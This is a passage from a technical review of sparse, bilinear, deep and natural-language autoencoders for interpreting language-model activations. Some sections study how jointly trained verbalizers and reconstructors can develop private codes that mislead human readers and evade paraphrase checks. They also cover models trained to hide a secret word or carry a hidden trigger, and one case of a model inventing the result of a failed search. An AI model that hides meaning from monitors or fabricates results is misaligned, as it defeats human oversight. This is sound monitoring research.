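| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7% | 68.4% |

PolySAE had a higher error than the ordinary decoder in seven of the 12 comparisons, the same error in two and a lower error in three, all three with Matryoshka autoencoders. PolySAE includes the ordinary decoder as a special case, so the best possible PolySAE fits its training data at least as well, and the higher errors probably come from how training went. On GPT-2 small, raising PolySAE's capacity limit from 64 to as much as 768 never brought its error below 0.55, while the ordinary TopK autoencoder reached 0.52. The errors give little evidence of interactions that a weighted sum misses.

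The probing results are much better. PolySAE raised F1 by about eight percentage points on average over ordinary autoencoders, but the gain was 11.7 points on GPT-2 small and only 3.3 on Gemma, the largest model. The gain also shrinks when the classifier can use more latents. Going from one latent to five added 12.3 points for ordinary autoencoders and 9.6 for PolySAE, which cuts the average advantage to between five and six points. So ordinary autoencoders already captured part of what PolySAE puts into one latent, but spread it over several.

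Probing tests only the latents, which a linear encoder computes in both designs, and not the product terms. The gain is therefore evidence that training with this decoder produces latents that track labelled concepts better, not that the language model multiplies concepts. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation between contexts, so the latents can stay general. That would explain the gain, but testing it would require comparing the latents' meanings across contexts with and without the product terms.

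They also checked whether the product terms only reflect which latents tend to be active together. For each pair of latents in GPT-2 small, they calculated the interaction strength from the decoder's weights and counted how often both latents were active in a million web documents. The correlation between the two was 0.06. For the ordinary autoencoder, they used the covariance of the two latents' values in place of interaction strength, and its correlation with the counts was 0.82.

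Covariance comes from the latents' values on text, so it rises when two latents are often active together, whereas interaction strength comes from fixed weights. A fairer comparison would use the covariance of PolySAE's own latents, or the ordinary decoder's weights. The correlation of 0.06 shows that interaction strength doesn't just reflect how often two latents are active together. But random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero, so the low correlation is not positive evidence that the products represent meaning.

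The remaining evidence consists of selected examples. In a text about espresso, the latents for "star, stars" and "coffee, tea" are both active on "Starbucks" and interact strongly. In another text, latents for "-ing", "stock, market" and "invest, investing" interact on "Investing.com". The paper contrasts the Starbucks case with an ordinary autoencoder, which activates a latent for "Apple, Google" on the same word. But a latent for well-known companies describes Starbucks reasonably well. Starbucks is named after a character in *Moby-Dick*, so the "star" latent may be responding to the spelling.

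Koromilas and colleagues did not edit any latents to see how the language model's output changed. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) says that this line of work describes representations and reconstruction, but not how latents combine in behaviour once their contributions have passed through the rest of the model.

### Bilinear autoencoders

PolySAE multiplies latents after encoding. Bilinear autoencoders multiply the coordinates of the activation itself, and reconstruct the matrix X = x·xᵀ instead of x. Each latent has a matrix W_i in place of a direction:

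z_i = xᵀ·W_i·x

X̂ = z₁·W₁ + z₂·W₂ + …

The decoder is again a weighted sum, but of matrices. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three kinds of latent, each less restricted than the one before:

- An atomic latent has the matrix w·wᵀ, so its value is (w·x)². It measures how much of one direction the activation contains and ignores the sign.
- A composite latent adds or subtracts the squares for a few directions from a shared list.
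- A quadratic latent can combine any number of directions from the list.

Composite latents work well for features that lie on a curve. If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, the latent x₁² + x₂² equals 1 for every day and 0 for any activation with no component in the circle's plane. An ordinary latent can't do this, because a dot product that is positive for Monday is negative on the opposite side of the circle. Subtracting squares is also useful, because (w₁·x)² − (w₂·x)² is high when the activation contains the direction w₁ but not w₂.

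However, the circle latent shows only that a day is present, not which one. Monday's matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. With W scaled to length 1, the latent reconstructs it as 0.5 in the top left and 0.5 in the bottom right, which leaves half of the squared length unexplained. The same is true for every other day. Other latents have to supply the day's position on the circle. A researcher can see this position by calculating the plane from W and plotting activations in it.

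For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, X has over a million entries. The training procedure avoids building it by expanding the squared error into

‖X − X̂‖² = zᵀ·K·z − 2·‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴,

where K holds the overlap between every two latents' matrices. A penalty also discourages latents from being active on many tokens. Unlike an L1 penalty, it depends only on how evenly a latent's activity is spread, so scaling all its values down doesn't reduce it.

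The researchers trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on every second layer of Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Quadratic latents had the lowest error at every layer tested, followed by composite latents and then atomic latents. Results on Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B were similar. This order is expected because every atomic latent is also a possible composite latent, and every composite latent is also a possible quadratic one.

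In most layers, bilinear autoencoders also had less error than a TopK autoencoder with 32 active latents. The paper converts the TopK error into the equivalent error for the matrix, which roughly doubles a small error. But bilinear latents have no sharp cut-off, so many can have small nonzero values at once. The comparison therefore didn't match the two kinds of code for length, and the lower error doesn't show that bilinear latents give a better description of the same length.

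The reduction in error also made the latents harder to interpret. At layer 18, about five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents, and many needed only one. Most quadratic latents used nearly all the available dimensions, so the autoencoder with the lowest error had latents that nobody could plot or easily name. Low-dimensional latents appeared only when the researchers required them.

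The paper also proves that atomic latents, which square the dot product, are far more selective than ordinary ones if both use the same threshold. With 1,024 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, a random activation of length 1 is about 10⁵⁶ times less likely to activate an atomic latent. But a squared value above 0.5 requires a dot product above 0.707 or below −0.707, so an ordinary latent with a threshold of 0.707 would be about twice as selective as the atomic one.

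Evidence that the latents are interpretable comes mainly from plots. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) inspected about 50 groups of latents from a smaller Qwen model, and roughly half showed some nonlinear structure. One group arranged the first digits of years in an off-centre circle. The autoencoder in the 2026 paper has a latent that places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another that takes opposite signs on "in" before a time and "in" before a place. Both papers show mostly hand-picked images, along with some random ones. Neither reports auto-interpretability scores for the latents, and the 2026 paper leaves probing them to future work.

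Different training runs produce latents that cover a similar space but differ individually. The 2026 paper compares autoencoders that differ only in the strength of the penalty on activity. Individual latents matched by 15–50%, while the space they cover matched by over 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and Gauderis had found over 99% agreement in the overall reconstruction between runs with different random starting weights.

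Two autoencoders can agree on the space their latents span but have different latents. For example, suppose one has atomic latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has them for (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). In each autoencoder, the two matrices w·wᵀ add up to the identity matrix, yet each latent in one overlaps equally with both latents in the other. Agreement on the space therefore gives no reason to prefer either pair as the model's own concepts. The 2026 paper accepts this and suggests asking which decomposition is most interpretable instead of which one is true.

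Both papers leave causal tests to future work, so nobody has yet removed a bilinear latent's contribution from these models and checked whether their behaviour changes as the latent's plot suggests.

### Deep sparse autoencoders

A deep sparse autoencoder adds ordinary neural network layers before and after the sparse code. *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (Abraham, 2025) uses the same number of added layers on each side, with a ReLU after each one. Such a decoder could learn the ReLU solution to the Starbucks example. The ReLU term would match the product term when "star" and "coffee" both equal 1, but when both equal 2, the ReLU term gives 3 and the product gives 4. A deep decoder can also learn many other nonlinear functions, so a latent has no single direction and no short formula for its interactions with other latents.

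Abraham trained the autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Those with one extra layer in both the encoder and the decoder had lower error than an ordinary autoencoder at the same sparsity. Abraham considers this unsurprising, since the deeper network can represent more functions.

Abraham tested whether the latents still make sense when the autoencoder is deeper. The test compared an ordinary autoencoder with two deep ones, one with an extra layer in both the encoder and the decoder, and the other with two extra layers in each. All three had 24,576 latents, with 128 active at a time. The deep autoencoders scored no lower than the ordinary one on fuzzing and slightly higher on detection.

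Deeper autoencoders also had more dead latents, which never activate and aren't scored. The scores may therefore come from different kinds of surviving latents, and Abraham doesn't claim that one design is more interpretable. The comparison also didn't hold the number of parameters fixed.

Abraham argues that these results are surprising if superposition fully explains why sparse autoencoders work. If a language model stores concepts as directions and one linear step can separate them, one might expect further layers to mix them up again. Perhaps people find sparse descriptions easier to understand, whether or not the model is built that way. Abraham also gives an explanation compatible with superposition, in which the extra encoder layers might group directions that often occur together and the decoder layers might separate them again. Comparing the weights of the encoder and decoder could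 help decide between these explanations, and Abraham lists this as future work.

O'Neill and colleagues had already found interpretable latents with an extra layer in the encoder only. Their decoder was still linear, so each latent had a fixed direction that a researcher could compare with the weights of later layers. A deep decoder rules out that comparison. Abraham acknowledges that the extra nonlinear steps obscure how latents connect to the model's mechanisms, but suggests that researchers might accept this for more meaningful latents. Detection and fuzzing can't show whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because they don't measure what the decoder does with a latent. Abraham did not remove any latents to see how GPT-2's output would change.

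### Feature integration

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tested how a nonlinear decoder affects a language model's output. It proposes that activations contain both the identity of concepts and the results of combining them. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the autoencoder's error from its latents.

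The second network has a linear part and a nonlinear part. The nonlinear part starts from

½·[(Σᵢ vᵢ·zᵢ)² − Σᵢ (vᵢ·zᵢ)²],

where vᵢ is a list of 300 learned numbers for latent i and the squares apply to each number separately. Subtracting the individual squares leaves only products of different latents. For "star" and "coffee", with both weights equal to 1, the formula gives star × coffee.

The second network reduced the error by 23.4%. Of the correction's total size, 95.5% came from the linear part and 4.5% from the nonlinear part. The linear part adds a weighted sum of latents to the autoencoder's own weighted sum, and the result is still a weighted sum:

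W_dec·z + W·z = (W_dec + W)·z.

Most of the correction therefore amounts to changing the directions in an ordinary decoder. There was also more to correct than usual, because Claflin kept only the 250 largest of the autoencoder's usual 1,024 active latents for this comparison. The directions had been trained for 1,024 active latents, so some refitting would be expected to help.

Claflin then trained all the parts together. The error was 0.162, which is 41.3% lower than the 0.275 for an autoencoder alone. But the paper also reports an error of 0.136 for the autoencoder used in the earlier stage. If the figures are on the same scale, the combined model reconstructed activations less well than that ordinary autoencoder.

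When the reconstructions were put into OpenLLaMA, the linear part reduced the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions by 50.9% compared with the autoencoder alone. The nonlinear part alone reduced it by 8.6%, and both parts together reduced it by 51.9%. The products in the nonlinear part can therefore improve predictions on their own, but they add only about one percentage point to the linear part's reduction.

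Claflin intervened on the version trained in two stages. Another sparse autoencoder split the second network's internal values into 7,500 latents. Claflin looked for one that combined emotion with formality, and chose the latent whose activity differed most between texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. Multiplying this latent by factors from −4 to 4 changed the scores OpenLLaMA gave to words such as "therefore", "devastated", "whatever" and "totally". The effect on informal emotional words differed from what separate effects of formality and emotion would predict (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part or a latent that had not responded to the texts produced no such interaction.

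This is better evidence that the nonlinear part matters than a reduction in error would be, because the controls make it less likely that an arbitrary change to the activation would have had the same effect. But the evidence comes from one latent chosen from 7,500, and its statistical significance is modest. It also shows how OpenLLaMA responds to changes in the reconstruction, not that the model's own layers combine emotion and formality in this way. Claflin could not work out what the latents in the nonlinear part represented from the text that activated them most strongly, which was usually words like "that" or closing brackets.

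## Decoders that rebuild activations from written descriptions

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a written description of the activation. A language model called the verbalizer writes the description, and a second language model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) had independently described a very similar method two months earlier.

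In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the line break included a prediction of a verse about a rabbit, and Opus then ended the second line with "rabbit". The same description included a quoted line about painting in a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

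Both models start as copies of the target, the model under study, whose own weights never change. Let h be an activation from layer ℓ of the target, scaled to length 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the target for their main evaluations.

The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation h multiplied by a large constant. They suspect that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer writes a description z one token at a time, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities, so the same activation gets a different description each time.

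The reconstructor keeps only the first ℓ layers of the target. It reads z inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset) converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². If both vectors have length 1, this error equals

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2·cos(h, ĥ),

so only the direction of the reconstruction matters.

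Chalnev reports a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which corresponds to a squared error of about 0.4 for vectors of length 1. The FVE compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄, which is 1 − ‖h̄‖², so calculating it also requires the length of h̄. If that length is 0, the FVE is about 0.6. If it is 0.5, the error from guessing h̄ is 0.75 and the FVE is about 0.47.

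### Warm start and joint training

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of an embedding, so the researchers give it a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text, without seeing the activation, and summarizes it as a list of the four or five features that would most help a language model predict what comes next. The last item always covers the end of the text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the FVE is usually 0.3–0.4.

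The warm-start prompt asks Claude to imagine what a model would be "thinking about". Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, point out that Claude's answers in practice describe the text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) therefore learns to describe text before it is trained to reconstruct activations from its own words. The warm start can have a lasting influence, and even an NLA that starts from deliberately false summaries can reach nearly the same fraction of variance explained (FVE) as a normal one.

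The second stage needs no summaries. Each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce the squared error.
4. The verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that led to a lower error, and training makes those descriptions more likely.

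The fourth step uses reinforcement learning because ordinary training requires outputs that can change by tiny amounts, and words can't. If two descriptions of the same activation leave errors of 0.3 and 0.5, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely, without identifying which words helped. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start behaviour, which helps the text stay readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

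Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

### What the method assumes

An NLA's reconstructor is a deep nonlinear network, so it doesn't have to build an activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions. For example, it could place the days of the week on a circle without a separate direction for each day.

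This approach assumes that a few hundred words can express what matters in an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be impossible to put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger.

The method also assumes that the target's early layers can already turn words into the right kind of activation. This is plausible because those layers computed the activation from words. But it also means the verbalizer could score well by restating the original text, which the reconstructor's layers would process much as the target did.

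The training objective can also fail to reward useful information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers a description that fits several possible activations. If their average is μ, the best possible reconstruction has an expected squared error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Without a description, μ is zero and the error is 2. A description that leaves only (1, 0) and (0, 1) reduces the error to 0.59. One that leaves only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) rules out just as many possibilities, but their average is still zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no credit for it.

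### How informative the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. A language model had to answer questions using only the NLA's descriptions. Scores improved during training on all five tests, though some gains were small. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%, so most of this ability was present after the warm start.

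The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the other two but the best scores on four of the five tests. This makes FVE a poor basis for comparing NLAs built for different models, but it doesn't prove that FVE is unimportant, because the three target models also differ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a language model given the original text would probably do well on every test. The tests therefore measure how much known information reaches the description, and much of that information was already in the text.

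Chalnev compared descriptions with linear probes trained on Qwen3-8B's activations at the last token of each text.

| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person described male or female? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
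| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe did better every time. The language result was close to chance because Chalnev had trained the verbalizer only on English, and it rose to 78.5% with multilingual training. In a separate multiplication test, the descriptions never gave the correct answer when it had two digits, although a probe could read the first digit from the activation every time, so the verbalizer was failing to report information that the activation contained. Anthropic's NLAs might do better, because Chalnev's descriptions were short, at 128 tokens, and the warm start used different data.

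A description can also be specific enough to identify an activation without describing it accurately. When Chalnev reconstructed 1,000 activations from their descriptions, the closest match to a reconstruction was the correct activation 95.7% of the time. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can test only whether a description identifies the right activation, not whether the description is accurate.

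Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, tested whether judges could identify the true account of a conversation using descriptions from Anthropic's public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. Judges then ranked the accounts. A score of 0% means a judge did no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. Judges using the Qwen NLA scored 58–74% when the alternatives came from other conversations. When the alternatives were close but false accounts of the same conversation, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge scored 92–100% when given the conversation itself.

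Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions showed if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is direct evidence that an NLA can omit a fact about the model's computation even when that fact is easy to read from the activation.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, an essay writer's native language and the period in which a book was written. The model was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions evidently contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. But the verbalizer might have inferred some of it from the text's general style, and a stronger model,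 Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone.

Longer training can raise FVE while making the descriptions less informative. Scores for identifying the book's period, and for naming a plausible method behind the answer to a maths problem, rose during the first 100 training steps. They then fell during the next 400, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace useful information with details that do more to reduce the reconstruction error.

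Writing quality also declined steadily in Anthropic's runs, and nothing in the reward would have prevented this. One cause may be that the reward used the logarithm of the error. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing the logarithm gave much better writing at the same FVE.

### Tests for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by changing each description and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French caused only small drops, which didn't grow during training. Summarizing it in two or three sentences, or removing contradictory claims, caused large drops, but those changes also remove ordinary information. The researchers conclude there is little evidence of hidden codes.

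These tests would detect a code based on word order, punctuation or the choice between synonyms, but not one that changes what the words stand for. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "chess" for tennis and "tennis" for chess, and the reconstructor has learned to switch them back. The FVE doesn't change, and translating the description into French preserves the switch, but a person reading the description would always mistake one game for the other. Denamganaï proves that no consistent relabelling of this kind changes any reconstruction score.

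A better test uses a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried this on small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so every fact was known. All five NLAs trained in the standard way developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. Of the statements about the affected details, 53–89% influenced the original reconstructor's output, but only 8–23% influenced an independent reconstructor's. True statements kept their influence with the independent reconstructor.

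Results for NLAs of real language models are mixed. Denamganaï found that, with the public Qwen NLA, an independent reconstructor was no worse than the original at telling true accounts from false ones. With the Gemma NLA, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests a private code. Neither reconstructor separated true from false accounts well, so private codes don't explain most of the problem.

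### How many claims are true

NLAs often confabulate, or invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into claims about the text and check each one. Zhang and Turner report that about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about other details. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

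Similar errors are common in other NLAs. Lek and colleagues checked four that Anthropic had released for open models. They counted the claims in each description that the text contradicted or didn't support, and measured how much of the description those claims took up. They also had a language model answer classification questions from the descriptions.

| Target model | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of description |
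|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

This standard is strict because a claim about what the model expects next can be correct without any support in the text so far. Still, the table shows that a description can help answer broad questions even when most of its individual claims are unreliable.

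Results differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and found that the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. The results may differ because of model size or because the judges used different rules. None of the three groups found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

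Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time and found that removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones. False claims could still help reconstruction, and removing those relevant to the text increased the error more than removing unrelated false ones. Both patterns held only on average, so a researcher can't use the reconstructor to check a particular claim.

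A false detail can help the reconstructor if it is close to the truth. Chalnev's verbalizer described a sentence about Alice giving apples to Bob as one about Sarah giving away marbles. The names and objects are wrong, but the description still conveys a female character giving away countable objects. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports a larger test on an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B, in which about 90% of the specific details were false. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while replacing the themes and style lowered it by only 0.072.

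Dingeto seems to have found the opposite. Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the public Qwen NLA, and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of the changes. This is a lower bound, because the test missed most effects that should have been there. Both results could be right if each detail contributes very little but together they contribute a lot.

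The details may also matter mainly at the end of the description. According to Zhang and Turner, earlier work found that removing the last paragraph, which covers the final token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two has almost no effect. An NLA they trained on only the last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for their full version. Much of the FVE therefore seems to come from describing the last few words of the text.

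Several researchers have tried to reduce confabulation by changing the reward. In the study of Qwen 3.6-27B, the reward included a bonus for names and numbers that appear in the original text. The share of names and numbers that appeared there rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419, so false details are not needed for that level of reconstruction. But the bonus also encourages the verbalizer to copy from the text, which makes a description more accurate without revealing more about the model.

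Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward the verbalizer's true claims and penalize its false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer became vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, their ordinary NLA invented references to Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward mentioned only an academic event, probably at a university. Adding the reward for only the last 50 training steps made claims much more accurate with little loss of detail.

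Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task. In their Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. This fixes the problem with the four directions. If the noisy copy could equally well be (1, 0) or (0, 1), a description that leaves only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) shows that the activation is (1, 0), so the verbalizer earns a reward for it. On Gemma-3-12B, 60.8% of the Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 77.8% for an ordinary NLA, and its descriptions were about as useful. The improvement was smaller on the other two models, and most claims were still unsupported on all three.

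### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and the sparse autoencoder latents active on the same text. They caution that agreement is hard to measure, because the descriptions often make specific claims while latents tend to stand for broad concepts. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king could still agree with a latent for Korean history.

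In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) report another informal link between the methods. They gave the verbalizer for Gemma-3-27B the direction of a single latent in place of an activation, and it sometimes wrote a reasonable label for the latent. In the reverse test, they gave the reconstructor an existing label, and the vector it produced was almost always very different from the latent's direction. They do not explain why the first test works.

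Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the main advantage of NLAs, apart from readability, is that they may be able to use information the target model stores nonlinearly, which a sparse autoencoder or linear probe might miss. NLAs also aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so they can describe an unusual combination without a latent for it.

The disadvantage is that the verbalizer is a capable language model and can draw its own conclusions. A sparse autoencoder's encoder does little more than take weighted sums, so it has few ways to add information that the activation lacks. If an activation shows that the text is a maths problem and includes the numbers, the verbalizer might solve the problem and report the answer, even if the target model hasn't solved it yet. Chalnev points out that a reader can't distinguish this from an answer that was already in the activation. Researchers also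 can't trace a statement to the part of the activation that produced it, whereas they can trace a latent to its direction.

Even an accurate description covers only one layer and one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model uses. Bazzani and Mossing tested versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the secret more often when given an activation from an earlier layer. Bazzani and Mossing then trained a verbalizer that takes activations from 28 layers at once. It revealed these words more reliably than the ordinary version and did about as well or better on their other tests, although its reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24.

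Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises looking for themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single claims, and confirming findings with other methods. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers who follow this advice use NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses, for instance when auditing a model before release or editing a description to steer the model's behaviour.

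### Cost

For Gemma-3-27B, the joint training stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is less than the 3,844 chip-hours that Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a large cross-layer transcoder on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. But the NLA covers only one layer, and the 576 chip-hours don't include the warm start.

The amount of computation needed to use an NLA is a serious problem. A sparse autoencoder needs only a small calculation for each activation, whereas Anthropic's verbalizer writes about 500 tokens. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for longer conversations, so researchers have to choose which parts to examine.

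Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. How well this works depends on how many tokens carry the information. Descriptions of the secret-word models mention the word mainly at the start of the reply, so averaging made it harder to find. Training the NLA on averages as well as single activations reduced this problem. When Qwen had made up the result of a failed search, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging made them easier to find until the averaging window became longer than the passage.

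Researchers may also not need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE.

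## Why low error does not show that a decoder describes the computation

A decoder has low error when the code and the decoder together contain enough information to rebuild the activation, but that information doesn't have to be about the steps the model takes. It can be a memorized list of activations, a copy of the text, or a pattern in the data that the model ignores. Memorizing and copying require an unusually large or flexible decoder, but even an ordinary sparse autoencoder can learn patterns that the model ignores.

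### Looking activations up in a table

Suppose a researcher trains an autoencoder with a million latents on a million recorded activations. The decoder can store each activation as one latent's direction, and the encoder can switch on the matching latent. Every reconstruction is then exact with a single active latent, but the code is only a row number in a table of the recorded activations. A decoder that can compute any function can do the same with just one latent whose value is the row number.

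Testing on new text exposes such a table, because most new activations won't be in it. But a table with a row for every possible text would pass that test, and ordinary training pushes decoders towards one. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out that rewarding sparsity at a given error favours wider dictionaries with fewer active latents, until only one latent is active for each activation.

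Their remedy is to prefer the shortest description. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone who must rebuild them to within an agreed error. The message contains the decoder, sent once, and a code for each activation. The million-row table's decoder contains all million activations, so sending it takes as many bits as sending the activations themselves, and each row number adds another 20.

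For a dictionary with D latents, the code for one activation takes at most about

L0 · (B + log₂ D)

bits, where B is the number of bits needed for a latent's value and log₂ D bits identify the latent. The table applies this to GPT-2 small, with B = 7.

| Description of one activation | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 numbers | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
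| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 7 + 128 × 15.6 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. The sparse autoencoder still has the shortest code, but the comparison favours it because its description explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

Description length can also discourage a dictionary from splitting concepts needlessly. Suppose two unrelated concepts each occur in 10% of texts. With one latent for each, an average of 0.2 latents are active, and stating which ones takes 0.938 bits. Using separate latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both" lowers the average to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours the split, but it raises the description length to 0.954 bits. If the concepts nearly always occurred together, a latent for "both"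 would shorten the description as well as reduce the average number of active latents.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with the same error. The widest and sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits from the training set, and the densest had latents for small spots. The autoencoder with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that many digits share. This result is encouraging for readability, but it doesn't show whether such latents match a network's computation, because the autoencoders described images rather than a network's activations.

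### Copying the text

In the last row of the table, 1,999 of the 2,006 bits identify the text. A much simpler decoder can use the same information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The text so far is therefore a complete code for the activation, and the model's own layers up to that point are a perfect decoder, with an FVE of 1. Yet the description contains only the text the model read.

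Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion. An encoder for it also exists in principle. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that transformer language models turn different texts into different activations. In billions of tests on six models, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues found no two texts with the same activations, and their algorithm recovers the exact text from the activations.

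Judging decoders by description length rules out the million-row table but favours input inversion over the sparse autoencoder. Someone who receives a text in order needs only one new token to rebuild each new activation, which takes 15.6 bits instead of the sparse autoencoder's 1,405. The input-inversion decoder is larger, but its size is fixed. The 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, and the shorter codes make up for that after about 1.4 million tokens, far less text than researchers use to train sparse autoencoders.

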